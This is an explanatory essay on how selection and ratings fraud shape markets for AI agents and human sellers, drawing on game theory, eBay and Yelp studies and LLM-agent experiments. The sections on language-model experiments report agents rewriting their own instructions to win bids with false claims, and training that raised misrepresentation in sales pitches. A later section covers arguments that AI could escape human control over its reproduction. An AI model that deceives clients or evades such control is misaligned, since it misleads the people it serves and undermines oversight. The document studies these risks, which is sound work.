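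In the example of the $500 fake rating, half of all agents are careful. A buyer gains $300 by hiring a careful agent and loses $600 by hiring a careless one, so it won't hire an agent it knows nothing about. If every careless agent bought a high rating, high-rated agents would be no better than average, so buyers would ignore ratings and each careless agent would have wasted $500. If no careless agent bought one, buyers would trust every high rating, and the first careless agent to buy one would make $500.

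The market balances when buyers break even on hiring high-rated agents and careless agents break even on buying ratings. Buyers break even when a third of high-rated agents are careless, which happens when half of the careless agents buy ratings. Careless agents break even when buyers hire a high-rated agent only half the time, because a 50% chance of $1,000 is worth the $500 that a fake rating costs. Careful agents still earn their ratings, but their profit falls from $600 to $100 once fake reviews are on sale.

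At this balance, a lower price for fakes reduces trust without increasing the share of careless agents that buy them. Buyers trust high ratings 90% of the time if a fake rating costs $900, and 50% of the time if it costs $500. Half of the careless agents buy a fake rating in both cases. A platform operator who counted only fakes might therefore think that nothing had changed, while honest agents were losing most of their reward for careful work.

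The balance disappears once faking costs less than earning the rating honestly. If a fake cost $300, buyers would have to trust high ratings only 30% of the time to make faking unattractive, but a careful agent would then spend $400 to gain $300. It would give up on its rating or buy a fake one too, and buyers would learn nothing useful from high ratings. If good and bad agents gain equally from being chosen, a market can be partly honest only when faking costs more than honest work.

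Mimicry works best when it is rare, because receivers have little reason to become suspicious. In the example, a careless agent makes its full $500 as long as fewer than a third of high-rated agents are fakes. Beyond that point, buyers lose money on high-rated agents and begin to turn them down. Chisausky and colleagues similarly explain that fish still fall for the anglerfish's lure because anglerfish are so rare compared with real prey that selection against taking the lure is too weak. The gamers in the earlier two-type model kept spreading because its buyers never became suspicious.

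Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, compared how easily full and partial honesty evolve in a game where a chick may signal hunger and a parent decides whether to feed it. For each kind of honesty, they generated 1,000 versions of the game with random fitness losses and gains, and started each version from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the versions where full honesty was possible, hardly any starting populations reached it. Partial honesty evolved significantly more often. It did best when the fitness loss from signalling was small but not extremely small, because at very small losses partial honesty comes close to a state in which parents never respond.

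These frequencies depend on drawing the costs and benefits at random, so they aren't predictions for a real market. But in Wagner's version of Spence's game, more starting populations also evolved toward partial honesty than toward full honesty. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, found that partial honesty can evolve and persist in simulations that include chance.

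Selection and adaptation can lead to different outcomes. In Wagner's model, the market circled endlessly around the partly honest state when players copied successful members of their own population, but settled there when some players instead switched to the best reply to current conditions. If operators mostly copy winning agents, a market might therefore alternate between periods of fakery and periods of suspicion, even if nothing outside it changes.

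### Reputation as a reason to cooperate

Spence's workers can't change how able they are, but an agent's operator can choose how much effort to pay for. Biologists study this kind of choice with the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gets a larger benefit b. *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses payoffs of b − c for each of two cooperators and zero for each of two defectors. Defecting saves a player c whatever its partner does, so players who meet only once have no selfish reason to cooperate.

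Reputation can give agents a reason to help others. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (1998), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund gave each player a public score that rises when the player helps someone and falls when it refuses. "Discriminators" help partners with good scores and refuse those with bad ones. They also give strangers the benefit of the doubt and help them. This is called indirect reciprocity because the reward for helping comes from someone other than the person helped.

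Suppose that nearly everyone is a discriminator and that a donor knows its partner's score with probability q. On average, each player gives once and receives once per round. A discriminator pays c and receives b. A defector pays nothing, but receives b only when the donor doesn't know its score, which happens with probability 1 − q. Discriminators do better if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

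q > c/b.

If a second check costs an agent $2 and saves its partner $10, checking can survive selection only if more than one partner in five knows the agent's record. The required share rises with the cost of the effort relative to what it saves, so if the same check cost $8, more than four partners in five would need to know the record.

Under image scoring, a player that refuses to help a known defector loses points, so punishing defectors damages its own reputation. A marketplace that marks providers down for declining jobs, whatever the reason, has the same flaw, since it penalizes agents for turning away clients who cheat. The "standing" rule, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, avoids this problem. A player loses its good standing if it refuses to help a partner in good standing, but it can refuse one in bad standing without penalty.

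In *How Should We Define Goodness?* (2004), Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 4,096 combinations of a rule for judging others and a rule for deciding whom to help. Each judgement could depend on the action and on both players' reputations. Eight combinations, now called the "leading eight", maintained high cooperation and kept defectors out. Under all eight, players earn a good reputation by helping a good partner and a bad one by refusing to. A good player can refuse to help a bad partner without losing its good reputation, and a bad player can restore its reputation by helping a good partner. The eight differ in the reputations they assign to players who help a bad partner and to bad players who refuse to help another bad player.

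The leading eight rely on everyone agreeing about who is good. Christian Hilbe and colleagues removed that condition in *Indirect Reciprocity with Private, Noisy, and Incomplete Information* (2018). Suppose Ana wrongly believes that Ben cheated someone, and refuses to help him. Carla thinks Ben is honest, so she judges Ana to be bad for refusing him. When Carla then refuses to help Ana, anyone who still thinks well of Ana will think less of Carla. With such errors, most of the leading eight were no longer stable, and cooperation could fall considerably even when one of them evolved.

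A public registry of agents' records could stop these disagreements from spreading, because everyone would read the same score. But one successful forgery could then mislead everyone who relied on the registry.

Reputation can also work through adaptation, by changing the behaviour of agents that learn from experience. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated 40,000 such agents on a grid, each playing with its four neighbours. Cooperation increased when highly rated agents lost more reputation for defecting and poorly rated agents gained more for cooperating. That might support penalising trusted agents heavily and letting others rebuild their reputations. But in some settings the simulation counted reputation directly as part of an agent's success, and agents could never move away or return under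 a new name.

### Who keeps checking

Once most agents are honest, buyers have little reason to pay for checks. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this problem for users and creators of AI systems, and defines trust as checking less often.

Each user deals with a creator for ten rounds. In each round, a user gains 4 from using a safe system and loses 0.8 from using an unsafe one. Creators gain 4 whenever someone uses their system. They lose 0.5 for making it safe, or receive a penalty for releasing an unsafe one, which is only 0.1 in the main simulations. Users follow one of five strategies. Some always adopt, some never adopt, and some check every round and stop using a system they find unsafe. Users with the fourth strategy check every round until they have seen three safe rounds, then check only a quarter of the time. With a safe creator, they average 4.75 checks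 over ten rounds. Users with the fifth strategy do the reverse, checking less often after three unsafe rounds.

In a large population where people copy successful strategies, the outcome depends on the price of a check:

| Price of one check | What happens |
|---|---|
| Low | Users who check remain common, and creators become safe |
| 0.5 (an eighth of the benefit of a safe system) | Checking and safety rise and fall in cycles |
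| 1 (a quarter of the benefit) | Users stop checking, creators become unsafe, and users then abandon the systems |

If all creators are safe, a user who never checks always does slightly better than one who checks, even when checking takes little effort. Accordingly, Bashir and colleagues find that a population made up entirely of any one type of checker is unstable. Checking can persist despite the effort because unsafe creators keep reappearing and make it worthwhile again.

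Safe behavior can also persist because users keep experimenting. Bashir and colleagues ran separate simulations with users and creators who learned by trial and error. With 1% of choices made at random, creators stayed mostly safe when checking reduced a user's payoff by 1, because some users kept checking occasionally. When the reduction was 2, checking died out and creators became unsafe. With 10% of choices made at random, 56% of creators were still safe at a reduction of 2.

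A penalty larger than the cost of safety makes a different outcome stable, in which creators build safe systems and all users adopt them without checking. But the model applies the penalty even when no user checks, so some other party must be detecting unsafe systems. A market that relies on clients' ratings may have no such party. Clients there also have more reason to leave the checking to others, because a rating helps strangers who did no checking. Bashir and colleagues leave out this free-riding, since each user in their model learns only about its own creator.

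### When identities and raters can be manufactured

The separating condition requires a high rating to cost bad agents more than good ones, or to benefit them less. A fake review costs the same whoever buys it, and researchers have measured that price on a live agent registry. Bad agents may also benefit more from a high rating. The gamers in the earlier two-type model made twice as much profit per job as honest agents, so they would be willing to pay more for a high rating.

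A penalty could make up the difference if operators couldn't escape it. In the example with $500 fakes, a careless agent stops buying them only if its expected penalty exceeds $500. If the platform catches one buyer in four after it has collected its $1,000, the penalty has to be more than $2,000. An operator that can open a new account for $20 would abandon the old one rather than pay. Warrants are meant to prevent this by taking the money in advance.

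Sparrows' signals stay honest because the birds that punish a cheat are independent of it. An operator that controls reviewing accounts is both sender and receiver, so it can approve its own claims. It can also give honest rivals bad reviews, which penalizes honest signals much as misread bibs do.

Manufactured raters also delay the suspicion that limits mimics. Buyers in the partly honest market stop trusting high ratings when they notice that too many highly rated agents disappoint them. Most x402 buyers in Ramji and colleagues' data did not return within the following month, so few gain much experience of their own. If they rely on other people's reviews, fake praise can hide the complaints that would have warned them. Mimics could then become much more common before buyers react.

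Fake records weaken Nowak and Sigmund's condition in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose that when a partner looks up a defector, it finds a falsely clean record with probability f. The defector now gets help unless the partner looks it up and finds the true record, which happens with probability q(1 − f). Ignoring the price of the fakes, cooperation pays only if

q(1 − f) > c/b.

If cooperation has a cost of $2 and a benefit of $10, and half of all partners look up records, cooperation stops paying once f reaches 60%. Returning under a new name has the same effect as a false record, because discriminators cooperate with strangers. If a defector can do this before every job, f is 100%, and cooperation doesn't pay even if every partner looks up every record.

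## What selection did to language-model agents in experiments

In theory, a market where operators copy profitable agents will change its agents even if the agents have no information that they are competing. Pilgrim and colleagues observed this in a simulated market of 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem without a calculator, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

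Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One version of the market fined them 500 for a wrong answer but let them write any amount for free. Another never fined them but charged 1 unit for each token they wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and were replaced. Each replacement received a rewritten copy of the prompt of a survivor picked at random from the five most profitable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rewrote the prompts, and was told to vary them but given no goal.

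At first, the average agent lost about 215 units a round in the market where errors were costly and about 209 in the market where tokens were costly. At that rate, it would have gone bankrupt in its fifth round. To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the first market or write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second.

The results below are averages over ten runs of each version:

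| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Founding agents (of 20) with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of final agents descended from the top founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The last column is a neutral control. It had no money, and each round two randomly chosen agents were replaced by rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Prompts could still change and pass to new agents, but agents gained no advantage from doing well. The control is needed because a language model may rewrite prompts in a consistent direction, for example by adding advice to work carefully. Accuracy rose even without selection, which may have been chance but affects how the other results should be interpreted. Fines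 appear to have raised accuracy by 57 points between the first and last rounds, but by only 27 points compared with the control. With the charge on tokens, accuracy fell by 27 points from the first round and ended 57 points below the control.

Three of the four final differences from the control were statistically significant. The exception was the extra writing by agents in the market with fines, which may have come from the rewriting alone.

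The agents had no information about how the market paid them, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote their prompts had no information about the market either. Yet late prompts in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator", while those in the market with fines included instructions to double-check work. The payment rule affected the prompts only by determining which ones were left to copy. Since no agent's prompt changed during its lifetime, this was selection and not adaptation. Interviewing the agents about their motives would have revealed nothing because they had no hidden plan.

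Charging for tokens also removed most of the variety among the agents. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control. Turnover can't explain the difference, because both versions replaced about two agents a round. Agents descended from one founder are likely to share its faults, and the population has fewer alternatives to select from if the payment rule changes.

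### Why accuracy fell when only tokens had a price

The market that charged for tokens did not penalize accuracy directly, but accuracy fell because it was correlated with token use. An agent that writes out the intermediate steps of a long multiplication uses more tokens and is right more often. The correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and about 0.8 within each version of the market, including the control, so it came from the underlying model and not from selection.

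A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose an agent's fitness depends only on its tokens, so that w = a − b × tokens. By the covariance term of the Price equation, selection then changes average accuracy by

Cov(w, accuracy) = −b × Cov(tokens, accuracy).

Accuracy falls whenever the fitness formula penalizes token use (b is positive) and wordier agents are more accurate, even though accuracy itself isn't in the formula. If wordiness and accuracy were uncorrelated, the same penalty would not change accuracy.

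Pilgrim and colleagues chose a known link between traits, but a platform's operators may not know which traits go together until they have selected for one of them.

Training can have side effects too. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales version, a model wrote two pitches for a product and 20 simulated customers chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write pitches like the winning one. The customers saw only the pitches, so their approval was like a rating from a client who can't check the work.

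People also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's 56% of the time. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, which El and Zou report as a 14% increase. The largest increase they report, 189% for disinformation, was a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of the Qwen model's posts about news stories. Under the same training, the share of the Llama model's posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

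False claims may have become more common because they persuaded customers, in which case the training rewarded them directly. But one training method raised the Qwen model's misrepresentation from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches while barely improving its sales, which looks more like a side effect. Either way, this is evidence about training, because El and Zou used the winning texts to change one model rather than having a population of agents compete to survive.

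### From payments to ratings

Pilgrim and colleagues' market used payments instead of ratings. Every agent got every job, so no one had to choose among agents, and the agents had no way to game the results. The market also graded each answer accurately, which few clients could do. The experiment therefore can't show how fast a rating system would change a real market, or whether gaming would spread.

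The experiment shows that cost pressure alone can spread bad work. Real agents cost money to run whatever their ratings, so operators always have some reason to prefer agents that write less, and ratings have to outweigh that reason.

Suppose a market both charges for tokens and penalises errors, but only the errors that clients notice. Agents like the final ones in the market with fines write 283 more tokens per answer than the silent calculators and make 84 fewer errors per 100 answers. If a bad review loses an agent 500 units of future work, the careful agents earn more only if

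0.84 × 500 × (share of errors noticed) > 283,

which requires clients to notice about two errors in three. Where they notice fewer, selection would favour quick, careless agents even if every review were honest. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test a market that priced both traits, though they suggest it as a next step.

### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents compete for clients and revise their own instructions. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with two bidders who have private strengths and weaknesses. In one, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. Neither bidder can honestly meet these terms, because one is within budget but needs 21 days, and the other is fast enough but charges at least $6,500.

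GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said. It also played an auditor who compared their statements with the private facts, and human reviewers largely agreed with its judgements. After a session, one bidder reflected on the result and rewrote its instructions. These are the results when nobody had given the bidders permission to lie:

| Bidder's model | Bids won, before → after rewriting | Sessions with a false claim, before → after |
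|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% |

When allowed to lie, bidders won 0% to 12% of bids before rewriting and 24% to 56% after. They made false claims in at least 90% of sessions both before and after rewriting.

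Most of the deception was there from the start. Rewriting made it more frequent. For instance, the share of GPT-5's turns that contained a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. The increase in wins is harder to interpret. The client had to name a winner, so the two bidders' win rates should add up to 100%, as they do in the tests where bidders debated each other. But the "before" figures come from a test in which each bidder made a single pitch, and those rates never add up to more than 16%. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a change in how Ying and colleagues ran or scored the contest. Even after rewriting, only one of the 12 combinations of model and instructions won more than half its bids.

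Ying and colleagues go further and describe deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, rare alternatives do worse. One could test this by filling a market with deceivers, adding a few honest bidders and seeing whether honest bidding spreads. Their experiment had one round of rewriting and no population that reproduced, so it showed adaptation but couldn't establish stability.

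One of its results suggests that deception may not be stable. In a market made up entirely of deceivers, the average bidder wins half the time, so deception is stable only if a rare honest bidder would win less than half. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues told some agents to rewrite their instructions without lying, and Gemini then won every bid against an opponent that had not revised its instructions. This isn't a clean test of honesty, because the supposedly honest agents still made false claims in about 40% of their turns.

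The better evidence that deception had an advantage is that it transferred more easily. When agents used their new instructions in nine unfamiliar scenarios, Gemini and Qwen agents that had aimed to deceive won every bid, while Qwen agents that had aimed to be honest won 67%. But no client ever discovered a lie or warned the next one, so the results show how bidders behave when they have no reputation to lose.

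### Cooperation with and without a record

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a version of the donation game in which the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. Donors saw what the recipient had given in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. No two agents met twice. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

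Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined in all five runs with GPT-4o, and sometimes rose and then collapsed with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, agents started by giving away 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold to last.

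The length of the record also affected cooperation. When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. This fits the theory of indirect reciprocity, in which a donor needs to know whether a recipient's earlier refusal was justified. A marketplace that reduces each agent's history to a single average removes that information.

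Selection was only one influence on the agents here. Vallinder and Hughes told them that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for it. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Without a neutral control, we can't tell how much of the change came from selection and how much from the way each model rewrites advice.

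In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when players have no records of each other's individual behaviour. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that ran on one of three models and had either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude. The models wrote strategies for three games about shared resources, and players could see only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Users then compared their earnings with those of a random peer and were more likely to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer had earned more.

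After 2,000 generations, selfish assistants dominated when people played in groups of 64. Depending on the game, 9% to 19% of users still had collective assistants, and welfare was 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of four, 18% to 56% of users had collective assistants, and welfare was 57% to 91% on the same scale.

Group size matters partly because of the payoffs. In one game, a player gives up 1 unit and the group shares 2 units equally, so the contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them. If half of all users are cooperative, this happens in one of every 16 groups of four, but practically never in a group of 64.

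This is selection among the settings, because profitable ones spread and others become rare. The users are adapting, since they copy a peer's settings and none of them disappears. The same distinction applies in agent markets when an operator stays in business but replaces its agents with copies of a rival's. Willis and colleagues suggest reputation as one way to protect cooperation in large groups, though they did not test it.

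### Will AI evolve like wild animals or domesticated ones?

These experiments bear on a wider dispute about whether competition will make AI dangerous. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet the three conditions for natural selection, and that heredity requires only that developers imitate what worked. Competition between companies and between armies would then favour what Hendrycks calls "selfish" systems, whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, intentionally or not. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will usually perform better.

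Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI can meet these minimal conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too and has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. So far, people decide which AI systems to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich would share Hendrycks's fears if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources.

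They also doubt that market competition necessarily erodes safety, since air travel became safer while airlines competed. That comparison works best where failures are as visible as plane crashes, and errors in an agent's work are often harder to see.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication has its own limits, and they quote Darwin's remark that people can select only for "external and visible characters". People have bred dogs to fight, and potato breeders have sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident. The silent calculators are another example of these limits, because Pilgrim and colleagues' market selected for token use, which could be measured, and the agents lost a trait that wasn't being checked.

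These experiments also bear on a disagreement about hidden traits. Hendrycks's supporters could say that an intelligent system will learn what the people selecting it want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it, and that they know of no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, inaccuracy built up within 25 rounds without any deception, because nothing in the market penalised it. But inaccuracy is much easier to produce than a drive for power, and none of these experiments produced agents that sought to dominate people or controlled their own reproduction.

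The dispute resumed in April 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. According to Stuff, Müller and colleagues agree that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely, but warn that AI could escape it. They want complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

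In his Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in living things. In July, he answered Müller and colleagues with a letter, *Domesticated, Not Feral: Why Evolvable AI Is Not Yet a Darwinian Threat*, and they replied with *The Threat of Evolvable AI Is Too Grave to Be Left to Intuition*. Another 2026 paper, by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, is titled *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. The silent calculators are at least a small example of harm without selfish motives.

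Agent markets fall between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. People still decide which agents to copy, but thousands of operators decide separately, and no central authority can stop an operator from copying a profitable prompt. An operator who tests an agent's work before copying it acts as a breeder. If software copies the top earners automatically, as in the test market Diagon, the payment and rating rules determine which agents get copied.

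## What ratings fraud did to human online marketplaces

Human online marketplaces have relied on ratings since the 1990s, giving sellers years to improve, leave or cheat. Two reforms at eBay let economists estimate how much ratings raised quality through adaptation and how much through selection. Selection here includes better newcomers joining as well as bad sellers leaving or losing business.

### Better conduct or fewer bad sellers

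Until May 2008, buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other positive, neutral or negative, so a buyer who complained risked a negative rating in return. eBay then limited sellers to giving buyers positive ratings. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) studied how sellers reacted once buyers could complain without that risk.

Ordinary ratings can't show whether the reform changed sellers' service, because complaints may rise when buyers become franker even if the service stays the same. Among users who mainly sold, the share of positive ratings fell by about 0.7 percentage points straight after the reform, with no such fall among users who mainly bought. Klein and colleagues therefore measured service with a second set of ratings, which eBay had launched a year earlier and the reform didn't change. In these "detailed seller ratings",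 buyers give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. Sellers see only 12-month averages and can't tell who gave them low ratings, so buyers had little reason to fear revenge for these ratings before or after the reform.

Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 users in five categories, from laptops to food and wine, for three years. About 5,200 of them sold enough to have a detailed rating.

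| Sellers | Average rating before the reform | Rise after the reform | Inactive by spring 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.71 | 0.058 | about 25% |
| Weaker half | 4.59 | 0.090 | 33% |
| Stronger half | 4.81 | 0.032 | 18% |

Because eBay's ratings bunch near the top, a rise of only 0.058 stars was enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile to about the 60th. Most of the rise came by October.

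The rise counts against a purely selective account because Klein and colleagues compared each seller with its own earlier record, so the departure of bad sellers can't explain it. It belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Sellers didn't leave any faster after the reform. The weaker half did leave more often than the stronger half, so there was some selection, but that was already true before the reform.

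Klein and colleagues think sellers chose to improve because it took little effort. In 470 earlier complaints, 43% of buyers mentioned poor communication, 38% an item that never arrived and 12% slow shipping. A seller can fix much of this by answering messages and posting parcels. General grade inflation is an unlikely explanation, since ratings had barely moved before the reform. Buyers also kept leaving detailed ratings at least as often as before, so unhappy buyers had not just moved their complaints elsewhere.

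The evidence on whether sellers left is weaker than the evidence on how they behaved. About 1.2% of sellers left each month before the reform, and the estimated change was an increase of 0.04 percentage points. The margin of error is wide enough to include an increase of about a third in the monthly rate.

Bad sellers can also lose business without leaving. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, used eBay's internal records of every electronics sale from July 2007 to July 2009. After the reform, negative feedback fell by 50%, low detailed ratings by 19% and disputes by 17%. They attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to sellers behaving better.

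In an invented example, a good seller and a bad seller each handle 100 orders. The good seller has 2 problems and the bad seller has 10. After a reform, the good seller handles 150 orders with 3 problems, and the bad seller handles 50 with 4, so total problems fall from 12 to 7. If the bad seller had lost the same business but not improved, there would have been 8 problems. Selection, the shift of orders to the good seller, therefore prevented 4 problems, and the bad seller's better conduct prevented 1.

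Hui and colleagues argue that Klein and colleagues missed the selection effect because their sample consisted of sellers who were already active a year before the reform, and such sellers seldom quit. Applying their own method to Klein's data, Hui and colleagues still attribute 48% to 58% of the improvement to selection. Klein and colleagues had also checked whether weak sellers shrank, but found no significant change at the reform in the number of ratings these sellers received. In the 2018 paper, Hui and Saeedi say that weak sellers lost market share mainly by leaving, but in a later paper they say that these sellers stayed and shrank.

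The broader definition of selection is more useful for agents because their share of the jobs matters more than their number. Even under that definition, a quarter to a half of eBay's improvement came from sellers who changed their behaviour.

### Who enters when a badge gets harder to earn

In September 2009, eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a stricter one, "Top Rated Seller". Powersellers needed 98% positive feedback and a detailed rating of at least 4.6. Top Rated Sellers also had to limit one- and two-star ratings and buyers' complaints to under 0.5% of transactions or to fewer than two. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) compared 400 eBay subcategories that the change affected to different degrees, because many more sellers lost their badge in some than in others.

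Their model predicts that a stricter badge will attract the best and the worst newcomers and put off those in between. Excellent sellers gain because the badge sets them further apart. Poor sellers gain because the group without a badge now includes decent sellers who have lost theirs, so buyers expect more of the group and pay more. Middling sellers lose because they could have earned the old badge but can't earn the new one.

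The quality of newcomers spread out, with the top deciles getting better and the bottom deciles getting worse. The effect was larger in subcategories where more sellers had lost their badge. Entry rose in those subcategories for about six months. Newcomers' average quality also rose, and it stayed higher. Many of the additional newcomers already had a badge from selling in another category, which suggests that eBay was attracting better sellers and not just motivating new ones.

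Among existing sellers, only those who lost the badge and won it back within three months by improving their service changed their behaviour significantly. Sellers who kept their badge had no need to improve, and for those far below the badge's requirements it presumably wasn't worth the effort. The badge also moved sellers higher in search results, but the findings were similar when Hui and colleagues controlled for this.

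A later change to eBay's badge had a similar effect near the threshold. According to the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), eBay began awarding the badge for things sellers could control directly, such as shipping on time, as shown by tracking data, and handling unresolved claims. Sellers improved on those measures, especially those close to the cutoff. A badge therefore gives the strongest incentive to sellers just above or below its threshold, and only to improve on what it measures.

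### Who buys fake reviews

Good ratings are worth faking because they bring in customers. Klein and colleagues cite a finding by Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder that an extra half star on the review site Yelp made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often. Fraud is hard to count because a successful fake looks like an honest review.

In *Fake It till you make it*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied review fraud using the restaurant reviews that Yelp's filter had hidden as suspicious, about 16% of those in their data. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious praise when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chain restaurants cheated less, as they depend less on Yelp because diners already know them. Restaurants with more local competition attracted more suspicious criticism, presumably from rivals.

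Boston University reported Yelp's filtering of reviews as proof that at least 16% are fake, but a filter can hide honest reviews and miss skilful fakes. To check their results, Luca and Zervas also looked at businesses that a Yelp sting had caught trying to buy reviews, and found a similar pattern.

Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier did not use filters in their 2014 study of hotels. They compared Expedia, which accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it, with TripAdvisor, where anyone could review a hotel. If a hotel's reviews were much better on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, the hotel may have posted some of them itself. Independent hotels with small owners had about seven more apparently fake positive reviews than chain hotels with large owners. Small owners keep all the profit from a fake review and don't risk a name shared by hundreds of hotels, as a large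 chain does. Hotels next door to such an independent had about six more apparently fake negative reviews than hotels with no close neighbour. This kind of fraud was limited, since the average hotel had about 120 TripAdvisor reviews.

In *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio directly observed Amazon sellers buying fake reviews. Sellers recruit reviewers in large private Facebook groups and typically refund the price of the product once a five-star review appears. Many of the roughly 1,500 products the researchers found this way already had plenty of reviews and high ratings.

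Buying reviews raised a product's average rating and number of reviews, but only for a short time. He and colleagues used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate the rating's effect on sales from the effects of other things sellers do at the same time, such as advertising. They found that the higher rating had a large causal effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, especially for new products. Their full study, *The Market for Fake Reviews*, concludes that most products with fake reviews are low-quality.

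Weaker sellers therefore seem to cheat more if "weaker" means lower in quality, but not if it means lower rated. An Amazon product with 4.5 stars may owe part of that rating to fake reviews the seller bought earlier, so a platform that investigates only badly rated sellers will miss many of the cheats. The Yelp results also suggest that fraud is often a response to circumstances. A restaurant that has just had a run of bad reviews has more reason to cheat than it had a month before. The earlier two-type model leaves out this kind of adaptation because it treats gamers as a fixed type.

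The Amazon results show that customers can partly correct inflated ratings by leaving one-star reviews when they receive a bad product. But by then the sellers had already made their extra sales. None of the three studies followed a market long enough to show whether cheats drove out honest sellers, which is the outcome that matters most for selection.

### How honest users make scores less informative

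Retaliation distorted eBay's scores even when every review came from a real customer. Hui and colleagues found that, before the 2008 reform, sellers answered 37% of buyers' negative or neutral ratings with a negative or neutral rating of their own, but did so for only 0.04% of positive ratings. They returned a buyer's positive rating 88% of the time. In the summer of 2007, at least half of the users in Klein's sample had a perfect record, which made it impossible to rank those users by their share of positive ratings.

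Retaliation against buyers who complain can make a worse seller rank above a better one, even when no reviews are fake. Suppose one seller disappoints 2% of its buyers, and all of them complain. Another disappoints 6%, but three-quarters of those buyers stay silent because the seller is known to retaliate. Complaints then come from 2% of the first seller's buyers and 1.5% of the second's, so the second seller has the better score.

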